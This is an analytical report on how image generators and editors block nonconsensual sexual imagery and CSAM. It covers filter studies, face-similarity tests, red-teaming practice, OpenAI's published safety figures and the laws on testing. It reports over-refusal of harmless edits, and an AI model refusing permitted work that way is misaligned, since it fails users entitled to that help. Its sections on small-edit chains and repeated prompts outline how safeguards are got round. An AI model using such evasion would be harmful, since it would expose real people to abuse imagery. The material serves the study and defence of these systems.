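In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, and nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the system to hide sensitive details, and three asked for something harmful. The researchers paired every picture with every instruction and sent the resulting 5,940 requests to image editors from Google (gemini-2.5-flash-image), OpenAI (gpt-image-1-mini) and Alibaba. Neither the Google model nor the OpenAI model is current.

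| Share blocked | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Instruction to hide details, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral or hiding instruction, safe picture | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Both systems reacted mostly to the text of a request. When the instruction was harmful, they blocked requests with safe and unsafe pictures at almost identical rates. OpenAI's system blocked every request with one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those with another, although a text classifier scored the two instructions as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that individual words trigger the refusals.

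The safe pictures came from the same risky themes as the unsafe ones, which probably explains many of the false alarms. On 200 everyday photographs, the share of harmless edits blocked fell to 3.6% for Google and 0.7% for OpenAI. At those rates, Google would still block 36,000 of every million harmless requests, and OpenAI 7,000.

The systems distinguished unsafe pictures from safe ones only when the theme was sexual. Google's editor allowed 24.4% of all edits to unsafe sexual pictures and OpenAI's allowed 14.8%, far lower rates than for safe pictures with a sexual theme. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long history of nudity classifiers. But a third of the instructions asked the editor to make the picture safer or to blur something, so OpenAI's system must have blocked at least 56% of those requests, and Google's at least 27%. This means a woman trying to blur her own face in an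 intimate picture might well be refused.

Alibaba's hosted image editor blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, but the open-weight model it is based on blocked none when the researchers ran it on their own machines.

Yang and colleagues used the same nine instructions for every picture, so their results only approximate nudification, where the instruction is about undressing a particular person. They also recorded only whether a system returned a picture, though an editor that accepts a harmful request may still produce a harmless picture.

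### A sexual picture with the same face

In August 2026, AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates online platforms, proposed a test that checks the edited image and ignores the wording of the prompt. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul would flag an edit only if the output is sexual and keeps the face of the person in the uploaded photograph. They suggest NudeNet or a CLIP-based classifier to detect sexual content, and open face-recognition software such as ArcFace to compare the faces by turning each into an embedding and measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings.

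The test was designed to find image-editing demonstrations on the hosting site Hugging Face that can undress people, but an operator could also run it on its own outputs. The face condition lets through nudes of invented people, which a nudity classifier alone would block. Neither condition detects consent, so the test also flags a woman's edit of her own picture.

Requiring both conditions lowers the true positive rate. If the nudity classifier catches 95% of sexual outputs, the face software recognises 92% of the faces, and their errors are independent, the combined test catches 87%. In a photo editor, the face condition also does little to reduce false alarms, because almost every ordinary retouch keeps the face. A holiday picture that the nudity classifier wrongly flags will usually meet the face condition too.

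Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the similarity threshold is arbitrary. They also found that nudity is too narrow a target, because some users of their own editing demonstration asked for sexualised poses or additions that left the woman dressed. A body-part detector would not flag such pictures. An embedding classifier or a vision-language model with a suitable policy might catch them, but the accuracy figures above don't include separate results for these pictures.

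The test also fails to cover celebrities when a user types a famous name and uploads nothing, because it has no face to compare with the output. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises celebrities, and note that 96% of the requests for nonconsensual sexual imagery in their demonstration targeted people who were not public figures. The demonstration probably understates how often celebrities are targeted, because it edited uploaded photographs and would have attracted people who had one. The test has the same difficulty with a classmate whose face comes from a fine-tuned model, and software that recognises celebrities would not identify her.

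### Recognising a generated face

All of this assumes that face recognition works on generated pictures. Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that there has been almost no research on this. Generated pictures differ from photographs in their fine statistical detail. The task also differs from border control, which needs certainty about who someone is. A victim is harmed if people who know her would recognise her, and they might do so even from a cartoon.

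Cooper and Farid (2026) made the closest measurements in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, had chatbots fill in the missing part and used ArcFace to measure how similar the results were to the originals. Two photographs of the same person had an average similarity of 0.71, and photographs of different people averaged 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.52 for Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT.

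Cooper and Farid then tried real photographs of masked US senators and set the threshold by how often the software was allowed to confuse two different people. With one false match allowed per 100 comparisons, ArcFace failed to recognise 8.1% of the completed faces. With one allowed per million, it failed on 52.3%. It hardly ever failed on pairs of real photographs. Results also varied greatly by chance, with 100 ChatGPT versions of one senator scoring from 0.29 to 0.54.

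These failures would probably be less severe for nudification, which normally leaves the whole face visible and close to the original. They are more relevant to pictures in which the model had to invent much of the face.

The averages and spreads that Cooper and Farid report imply thresholds of about 0.23 for one false match in 100 and 0.42 for one in a million. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a paper on previews of cosmetic surgery, plots 0.6 as a rule of thumb and warns that the right value depends on the software and the acceptable rate of false matches. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.6 would reject about 8% of the genuine pairs in Cooper and Farid's data. An operator that copied a threshold from another system could miss many victims without knowing it.

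A high similarity score can also mislead. Similarity to the uploaded photograph rises when the output keeps the same pose and gaze, so *Meta-LoRA* (2025) recommends comparing the output with other photographs of the person, which an operator will rarely have. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) reports that some face swaps resemble a person's photographs more closely than a real photograph of that person does, according to both ArcFace and a second system. These scores don't quite match what people see. Mai and colleagues describe a study that used a similarity threshold to link synthetic faces to real ones. Some of the matches contained no visible face, and people disagreed about whether others looked alike.

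People also judge likeness differently. *AlignFace* (2026) criticises existing similarity measures for assuming a "universal observer" and ignoring differences between populations. Mai and colleagues add that tattoos, skin marks and hand veins can identify someone, but it is unclear whether generated images preserve them.

Face recognition also works less well for some faces than others. *FaceKit* (2026) found that ArcFace separated patients with rare diseases less cleanly than the adults in standard benchmarks. The scores for pairs of the same patient and pairs of different patients overlapped by about 6%. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a reviewer agreed with the DeepFace library's labels of apparent gender for 48 out of 50 generated people, but classifying gender is far easier than distinguishing one woman from another.

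Searching for a face in a list is harder than comparing two pictures, because every comparison can produce a false match. If an operator checked every output against 10,000 celebrities, with one false match per 100 comparisons, each picture of an unknown person would match about 100 of them. With one false match per million comparisons, only 1% of such pictures would match anyone, but at that setting ArcFace missed more than half of the senators' reconstructed faces.

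The system then has to treat the match as a real person. The chatbots in Ren's experiment sometimes treated pictures labeled "AI-generated" as showing no real person. Ren recommends that a system identify whose likeness a picture shows before considering where the picture came from.

### Small edits and moving pictures

A series of small edits can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one without any single request looking serious. *SEED* (2026) measured chains of four edits to faces and found that consecutive pictures had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 on a common measure where 1 means identical. A filter that checks only the latest change will detect little at any step. An output classifier that checks each picture on its own has a better chance of catching the sexual image, provided that the final picture crosses its threshold.

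The face may drift in the meantime. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, made about a million pictures by applying four successive edits to photographs of celebrities, changing their hair, accessories or pose. After every edit they compared the face with reference photographs of the same celebrity and took the highest similarity. They summarised each series by the average loss:

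¼ Σ (*S*₀ − *S*ₖ)/*S*₀

Here *S*₀ is the similarity before editing and *S*ₖ the similarity after edit *k*. Most of the six models kept more than 70% of the original similarity on this measure. When similarity keeps falling, however, the average understates the loss in the final picture. For example, if similarity starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.81, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54, the average loss is 25%, but the final picture has lost 40% and would fail a threshold of 0.6.

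Several models preserved young faces better than old ones, and two of the six showed consistent differences by sex and skin tone. A face test with a single threshold would therefore protect some people less than others. Nair and colleagues also counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. These were more common for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people. None of the edits was sexual, so it is unknown how much faces change during nudification.

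An operator can reduce the problem by keeping the first photograph, comparing every later output with it, and reading all of a session's instructions together. This takes more computation and means storing users' pictures for longer.

Checking every frame of a video gives an image classifier many chances to make a mistake. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one frame in 70% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier tends to treat them the same way. Checking one frame per second takes less computation and causes fewer false alarms, but it has only a 50% chance of catching nudity that lasts half a second.

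Single frames also leave out movement, which can make a clip sexual even when each frame would pass a filter on its own. A classifier that analyzes the whole clip could detect this. GuardReasoner-Omni covers video and sound as well as text and images. Mai and colleagues describe SafeGen-Bench, which tests video generators with text and images that are harmless separately but likely to produce harmful clips together. Its ten categories include celebrities, privacy and sexual content, though it does not focus on nudification.

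## Red-teaming and the results developers publish

The filter tests described so far mostly used fixed sets of pictures and instructions. A developer also needs to know what happens when someone deliberately tries to get around the safeguards of the whole service. In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the system produce forbidden content before the public does, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

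### How an exercise runs

The developer first defines what counts as a failure, and this definition decides much of the result. Suppose a tester gets the system to produce a picture of a colleague in a bikini. That counts as a failure under a policy against sexualising real people, but not under one that forbids only nudity.

Next the developer chooses testers and tells them which topics to test. Before adding an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) tested the raw model internally to learn what it could do. It then brought in vetted external testers, some from its own network of red-teamers and some from Scale AI, a company that supplies people to label data and test models. They worked through a list of priority topics and were free to develop their own ways around the safeguards.

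Testers have to save everything about an attempt, including any uploaded picture and the earlier conversation, or nobody can repeat it. A person or a program then compares each output with the written policy.

Developers can respond to red-team findings by changing the model, the filters or the product. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, uses its testers' findings in fine-tuning and in small add-on files that steer the model away from unwanted content, according to its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*. Sometimes developers leave out a feature instead. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes work with internal red-teamers on risks such as the nonconsensual use of someone's likeness. OpenAI then launched the video app by invitation only, with no video uploads and with limits on uploading pictures of realistic-looking people. Such restrictions also stop attacks that testers didn't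 anticipate, but they block harmless uses such as animating a family photograph.

The last step is to retest the repaired safeguards. OpenAI did this by turning thousands of its outside testers' conversations into an automated test with two measures. *not_unsafe* records whether the system avoided producing anything that broke the rules, and *not_overrefuse* records whether it avoided refusing requests that the rules allow. A system that refuses everything would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. The testers were trying to break the system, so even their permitted requests were probably close to breaking the rules. The over-refusal rate on this test is therefore likely to be higher than the rate for ordinary users.

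A retest can make a developer's safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose testers find 1,000 successful attacks, and the developer trains a filter on 800 of them and sets 200 aside. If the filter then stops 99% of the 800 and 80% of the 200, the 80% is the better estimate of the share of new attacks it would stop. Even 80% may be too high, because the same testers wrote both groups, and other people will try different attacks.

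### Experts, crowds and programs

Specialists are best at finding the methods that abusers actually use. Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that this is partly why her research group interviews people who make AI-generated sexual content, and that red-teaming doesn't always reflect what such people do. But specialists are few and expensive, and they can try only a limited number of things in a week.

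A larger crowd of less specialised testers covers more phrasings and languages. It may also produce many versions of the same trick, especially if the developer pays for each success, so a thousand successful attempts could expose only a handful of separate weaknesses.

A program can repeat thousands of test conversations after every change to a filter, whereas repeating 5,000 five-minute conversations by hand would take more than 400 hours. But a program that only replays old attempts won't find new kinds of attack. One that writes its own attacks can search much more widely, but it will search for whatever its grader counts as a success, including harmless pictures that the grader wrongly labels as forbidden.

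In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) warn that exposure to abuse material and the strain of adversarial testing can also cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder in human testers. That is a good reason to have software do the repetitive part of the testing.

Testing nudification also requires a photograph of a person. When Redmiles's group tests an application, it usually generates a picture with the face covered and checks that nobody could identify the person. This avoids creating a new victim, but the result could be wrong for a service whose filters react to visible faces. Using a consenting adult's photograph would make the test more realistic.

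The law largely prevents developers from testing directly whether a model can generate CSAM, so they use harmless proxies or don't test at all, as Kale and colleagues report. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* promises testing of text, image, video and audio "to the extent legally permissible", and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was holding back such testing at mainstream developers.

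### Checking the automated grader

A large automated test produces too many pictures for people to review, so a classifier or a vision-language model usually grades them. The developer checks its reliability by having people label a sample without seeing its grades, then comparing the two sets of results.

Simple agreement is a poor measure when unsafe pictures are rare. If 10 pictures in 1,000 are unsafe, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with the people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this:

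(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the useless grader, both are 99%, so kappa is zero.

The sample has to include pictures that the grader called safe, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. Finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen "safe" pictures only rules out an error rate above about 1%, which isn't much use when the failure rate the developer wants to publish is also about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures.

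If the developer knows the grader's true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*, it can correct the result. A grader labels a share *m* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* of the pictures unsafe, where *p* is the true share, so

*p* = (*m* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Suppose the grader labels 1% of pictures unsafe. If it catches 90% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones, the true share of unsafe pictures is about 0.6%. If it catches only 60% and never flags a safe picture, the true share is about 1.7%. A published figure of 1% could therefore overstate or understate the true share.

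Correction doesn't help much if the grader resembles the filter under test. If the same classifier with the same threshold does both jobs, it will grade every picture that gets through as safe, because it has already blocked every picture it classifies as unsafe, and the filter will get a perfect score. The developer should measure *T* and *F* on pictures that have passed the filter, since those are the hardest for the filter to classify.

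### OpenAI's results for Images 2.5

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 provides an example of these measurements. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has a separate card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so the figures here describe the previous model.

Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and has checks before and after generation like those in Images 2.0. OpenAI also analyses the uploaded picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. This addresses the weakness Yang and colleagues found in an older OpenAI editor, which reacted mostly to the words of the instruction.

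OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. Each prompt resulted in a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI used Images 2.0 as a baseline.

| Prompts and model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories, 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
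| All categories, 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual, 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual, 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual, 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| "Other", 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| "Other", 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| "Other", 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

Most forbidden requests produced a harmless picture, but sexual ones usually produced no picture, so protection against sexual content depends heavily on blocking. These figures don't show what the generator would have drawn without the checks, because OpenAI counts requests blocked before generation together with finished pictures blocked afterward.

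The sexual failure rate appears to have fallen by three quarters between Images 2.0 and Sunburst. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but all nine percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts or a multiple of 193. If there were 193, Images 2.0 failed on four, Flare on two and Sunburst on one. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would then be 0.6% to 5.2% for Images 2.0 and 0.01% to 2.9% for Sunburst.

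OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. With only 193 prompts, the comparison on sexual content was very unlikely to produce a significant difference. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, it failed on one prompt that Images 2.0 also failed on, and only Images 2.0, the older model, failed on three others. If the two models were equally good, all three of those results would still favour the same model a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses would all come up the same.

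### What goes into the percentage

The sexual category doesn't measure nonconsensual sexual imagery, because OpenAI doesn't separate prompts about invented people from prompts about real ones. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to break the safeguards and requests that include a picture. An attempt to undress a classmate in an uploaded photograph could belong to either the sexual category or "Other".

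The average for "Other" gives very little information about real people. If prompts about real people made up a tenth of that category, their failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 16%, given Sunburst's overall failure rate of 1.64%. A separate row for edits of real people's photographs would be far more useful to anyone worried about nudification. OpenAI also runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card has no separate figures for them.

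The choice of prompts affects the results as much as the choice of categories. OpenAI calls its prompts "challenging" and warns that the results do not represent ordinary traffic, but it doesn't explain how it chose the prompts. A developer could raise its score by including many easy prompts or lower it by keeping only the hardest. If it picked prompts because the old model had failed on them, the new model would look better even if both were equally safe, since some of the old failures happened by chance and would not recur in a second run.

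OpenAI deserves credit for testing the whole service, because a test of the image model alone would give little information about what a ChatGPT user can obtain. The result does not apply to products that use the same model with different filters, so a developer that sells access to other companies should test that access too.

OpenAI reports one outcome per prompt, but a real user can try the same prompt again. If every attempt had an independent 0.52% chance of success, 577 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one forbidden picture. The single failure might instead have come from a prompt that works every time, in which case anyone who found it would need only one attempt. Running each prompt twenty times would distinguish these possibilities.

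The card has no figure for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, although OpenAI tracked it for the 2025 image generator. The "blocked" figure doesn't measure it, because every prompt in this test was meant to produce something forbidden. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reduced failures by recognising abuse better or by refusing more requests of every kind. Over-refusal could easily affect more people than the failures do. Yang and colleagues measured a 0.7% refusal rate for harmless edits in an older OpenAI editor, and at that rate four billion requests would mean 28 million refusals.

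Nor does OpenAI report how often its automated grader agrees with people. It acknowledges that the labels may contain errors.

### From 193 prompts to four billion pictures

The overall failure rate of 1.09% comes from a test that used adversarial prompts, which almost nobody sends, so it can't be used to estimate how many unsafe images people create in ordinary use. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and applying the test's failure rate to that total would give about 44 million unsafe images a week, which is far too high.

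The calculation needs another factor:

failures = requests × share that are forbidden sexual attempts × failure rate per attempt

OpenAI says it has studied how harm arises in real use, but the card does not include the middle number, so the table below uses three assumed values. The calculations count the 4 billion images as requests and assume that Images 2.6 fails as often as Sunburst did and that real attempts are as hard to stop as those in the test.

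| Share of requests that are forbidden sexual attempts | Attempts per week | Expected failures per week at 0.52% | Range if the true rate is 0.01% to 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 20,700 | 525 to 114,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | 207 | 5 to 1,140 |
| 1 in a million | 4,000 | 21 | 1 to 114 |

The unknown share of abusive requests changes the answer by a factor of 1,000, and the small number of test prompts adds a factor of about 200. A more accurate failure rate would help, but the share of abusive requests is more uncertain. Only the operator can measure that share, and it can count only the abusive requests it recognises. It could estimate the rest by having people review a random sample of requests, though this would intrude on users' privacy.

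These failures would be sexual pictures of all kinds, including nudes of invented people. An unknown fraction would show someone real.

The total number of failures also grows as people generate more images. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported a volume of more than 3 billion images a week. If that volume rises by a third and nothing else changes, the number of failures also rises by a third, but the published percentage stays the same.

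### Video, and a classifier for abuse material

Testers have more to check in video. For Sora 2, OpenAI scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and applied stricter thresholds to videos in the public feed. The same clip could therefore pass for private viewing but fail for the feed, so a single failure rate for the app would have combined results from two standards.

OpenAI applied extra safeguards to any video with a user's recorded likeness, or "character", and the person depicted could choose stricter settings that limited embarrassing situations and changes to their appearance. A proper test would try the same request with and without a character, and with the stricter settings on and off. An average over these cases could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

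OpenAI's (2026) model card for its CSAM image classifier, published in November, covers offline evaluation, online evaluation and testing by outside partners under separate headings. An offline test uses a fixed collection of labelled pictures, so the developer can calculate how many forbidden ones the classifier misses. An online test uses real traffic, where the developer can check what the classifier flagged but can't easily count what it missed. Reports of both kinds would also be useful for image generators.

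### Google, xAI and Meta

Scores from different companies are rarely comparable because each company writes its own policy and chooses its own prompts. An outside test can at least give several generators the same prompts. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* used the T2ISafety benchmark and rated 52% of the results from Google's Nano Banana Pro as safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both did particularly badly on violent and disturbing content. These are overall figures, with no separate result for sexual pictures of real people. They can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09%, which came from different prompts and a different grader.

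XSafeAI also found that Google's system tended to change a forbidden request and draw something milder, whereas Seedream either blocked the request or let it through. When a forbidden request did get past Seedream's filters, the pictures were often highly toxic. OpenAI's system blocked 89% of sexual prompts and turned 10% into safe pictures, so it seems to rely more on blocking. The card gives the number of failures but not their severity, so it is unknown whether OpenAI's rare failures are also worse than average.

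xAI, the company behind Grok, has mentioned trying new technical controls, but Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues in July 2026 that many cases of nudification were still occurring. Those cases suggest that the controls can fail, but they don't give a failure rate, because outsiders can't count the attempts that xAI blocked. AI developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms, according to Kale and colleagues. A company may run good tests and keep the results private, but outsiders then have no way of knowing.

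A risk can come from a product's design as much as from the model, as with Meta's AI app. In 2026, the app invited users to tag people's Instagram accounts and make pictures of them based on their public photographs. DiResta recalls that Meta withdrew the feature after a guild of creators complained. She also points out that an outsider could not ethically test whether it worked on the accounts of under-18s. Meta could have checked that with its own test accounts. But a failure rate for forbidden prompts would not have settled whether the app should let strangers use someone's photographs at all.

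### A review of seven providers

Redmiles and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation, have examined how seven developers try to prevent nonconsensual sexual imagery. Redmiles described the findings to DiResta and colleagues in July 2026, shortly before the report was due out.

The review found many descriptions of safeguards but very little public information about how well developers evaluate them. Most of the safeguards were filters on the developers' own products. The researchers also interviewed some of the companies and found them vague about what they were defending against. It was often unclear whether a company was concerned only about its own service generating an image or also about its chatbot writing code or instructions for making one elsewhere, and whether its defences covered customers who reach the model through a programming interface. The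 companies were also vague about what counts as a likeness, and even about what counts as nonconsensual sexual imagery.

Every percentage above depends on graders' labels. Graders can't label a bikini edit or a recognisable cartoon consistently if the company hasn't decided whether such images break its rules.

None of the seven showed deterrence messages for nonconsensual sexual imagery, though two planned to. These messages warn users that they appear to be requesting content that may be illegal to share. Redmiles knows of about three studies of the idea and considers the results promising. The warnings would take little effort to try, and a developer could measure the effect by showing them to a random half of blocked users and comparing how many in each half try again. They would probably deter impulsive teenagers more than determined abusers.

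Redmiles gave these findings in a conversation and didn't say which company did what, so they can't be used to rank the seven companies. They suggest that the gaps in OpenAI's card are fairly ordinary.

### What testing can prove

Testers can prove that a weakness exists by producing one forbidden picture, but a thousand failed attempts only let them estimate an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks. Those failures don't measure how well a method that nobody has thought of yet would work.

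Two teams that work separately can estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 weaknesses and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 finds are also 30% of all the weaknesses, the total is 100. Together the teams know of 58, leaving about 42. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

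Finding a weakness in one company's product also doesn't protect people who use, or are targeted with, another company's. The legal scholar Kate Klonick told DiResta and Redmiles that when she interviewed people at OpenAI about its red-teaming, roughly a year and a half earlier, they already knew of a trick the public had not yet discovered for disguising requests for sexual pictures. Users of X later used it on Grok. Klonick was speaking from memory, and her account doesn't establish whether xAI's testers also knew of the trick. Still, it supports the case for developers privately warning each other about the weaknesses they find, as software companies often do with security flaws.

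Repairing the weaknesses that red-teaming finds can slow abuse, even if abusers always move on to another weakness. If the improvement from four failures in 193 to one is real, and attempts are independent, an attacker who once needed 144 attempts for a 95% chance of success now needs 577. That gives the operator over 400 more chances to notice the abuse and close the account.

Testing only works if it continues after release, because new ways to bypass safeguards spread and every new version of a model behaves differently. Even then, test results alone can't settle what to release. Redmiles asks what a company should release if it knows the odds of harm and can't reduce them, and raises the possibility of allowing video generation only when it doesn't involve real people. OpenAI partly did this when it limited uploads at the launch of Sora 2.

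## What the law requires of safeguards and allows in testing

A developer can send a thousand adversarial prompts to its own image generator and study the adult nudes that get past its safeguards. If it tests for CSAM the same way, every successful attack creates illegal material, whatever the tester intended.

Consent removes much of this problem for adults, but nobody can consent on a child's behalf. In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult is an offence only if that person did not consent, so a tester can try to undress a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to it.

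### Testers in the United States

American companies and researchers have no federal protection if they generate CSAM to test a model, according to Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found no federal exemption for such testing.

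Testers can't always tell in advance which pictures would be criminal. According to Mai and colleagues, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that free-speech law protects wholly synthetic pictures, except for obscene ones and those showing an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value, which no program can determine from the picture alone. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that software developers, researchers and company representatives could also be liable for CSAM that a model's users generate, depending partly on the model's intended purpose and the company's moderation policies.

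Developers therefore use harmless proxies, such as the child wearing glasses, or test the component concepts separately. The child-safety organisation Thorn suggests that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can combine the two. This is a cautious rule for deciding what to leave out of a model, but it can't measure how well a finished service is protected. Two chatbots that can draw both components would get the same result on the component test, even if one blocked every attempt to combine them and the other blocked none.

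Thorn depends on outside partners who can legally store and review CSAM, and its engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback when a detection model performs badly. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts online services from two state CSAM offences when they generate the material in good-faith adversarial testing. The governor signed it in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. Mai and colleagues list no state exemption, so they appear to have missed this one. It covers only testing done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer, which seems to rule out auditors the developer hasn't invited. It also gives no protection against federal charges.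 In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks other states for a similar safe harbour, which wouldn't protect against federal charges either.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Mithani that the most useful step would be a short federal law protecting this kind of testing. The Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. Because offenders could pose as testers, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors, although this would again leave out independent auditors. Some people in Congress also object that such a law would help large technology companies when it ought to punish them.

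### Authorised testing in Britain

Britain has chosen a licensing scheme. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test for CSAM, extreme pornography or nonconsensual intimate images, and so can't find out when their safeguards fail. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers. The defence covers testing whether a system can produce prohibited material and investigating whether someone built it for that purpose.

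The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. Breaking the conditions could become an offence, punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but not each authorisation. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it expected technology firms and child-safety charities to take part, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

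When the relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026, only the power to write the regulations took effect. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the scheme was not yet operational, so for now a British tester who generates CSAM is in much the same legal position as an American one.

Once the British scheme is running, it should be harder for offenders to exploit than an automatic exemption, because officials will know who is testing and under what conditions. But the government will decide who may test, and a small research group could struggle with the fees or the wait. An American developer that used a British tester would presumably still have to keep the resulting pictures out of the United States.

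The scheme could also show how far to trust proxies. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations repeat proxy experiments on real material. If a filtered model that took 12 attempts to draw a child with glasses took 10,000 to produce CSAM, the existing experiments would greatly understate how well filtering works, whereas if it took five, they would overstate it.

### The European ban

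The European Union regulates the generator as a product. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the two prohibitions that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 added to the EU's AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, but the prohibitions did not apply until 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

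One prohibition covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person. It applies unless that person has provided "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The other covers CSAM, with no exception for consent. Companies that violate either prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

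The consent requirement is strict. Sora users who uploaded photographs of other people had to declare that those people agreed, but it's hard to see how a stranger's declaration could count as explicit consent from the woman in the picture.

The EU ban covers systems designed to make the prohibited material, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and systems that reach the market without adequate technical safeguards, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). A general-purpose photo editor with adequate safeguards can therefore stay on the market even if those safeguards sometimes fail. The law needed some condition of this kind because no technical safeguard can prevent every forbidden picture.

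The regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as data cleaning, refusal training and abuse detection, but these don't settle what counts as adequate, because a developer could adopt all of them and do them badly. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, and it runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies already have to comply, even though the guidelines on how to do so aren't final.

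Under the final text, changing an existing picture doesn't count as "manipulation" if the change neither exposes more of anyone's intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban therefore allows a woman to have her own face blurred in an intimate photograph, although the image editors that Yang and colleagues tested might well have refused to do it. It is less clear whether the ban allows sharpening a leaked photograph, since greater detail could count as greater exposure.

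Europe has not created a general right to test models for CSAM. Orrick notes that the CSAM prohibition is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, so whether such testing is lawful probably depends on the member state.

### Reasonable safeguards in Arkansas

Arkansas had made safeguards a matter of liability more than a year earlier. Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025), now Act 827, makes it a crime to create or distribute a realistic fake of an identifiable person nude or engaged in sexual conduct without that person's consent. The state's attorney general can also sue the provider or developer of the generator if two conditions hold:

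- A prompt-based generator produced all or most of the picture.
- The provider or developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place" against such pictures.

The Act does not define reasonable safeguards. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a developer that releases an open-weight model with a removable filter still has a safeguard "in place" after a user deletes the filter.

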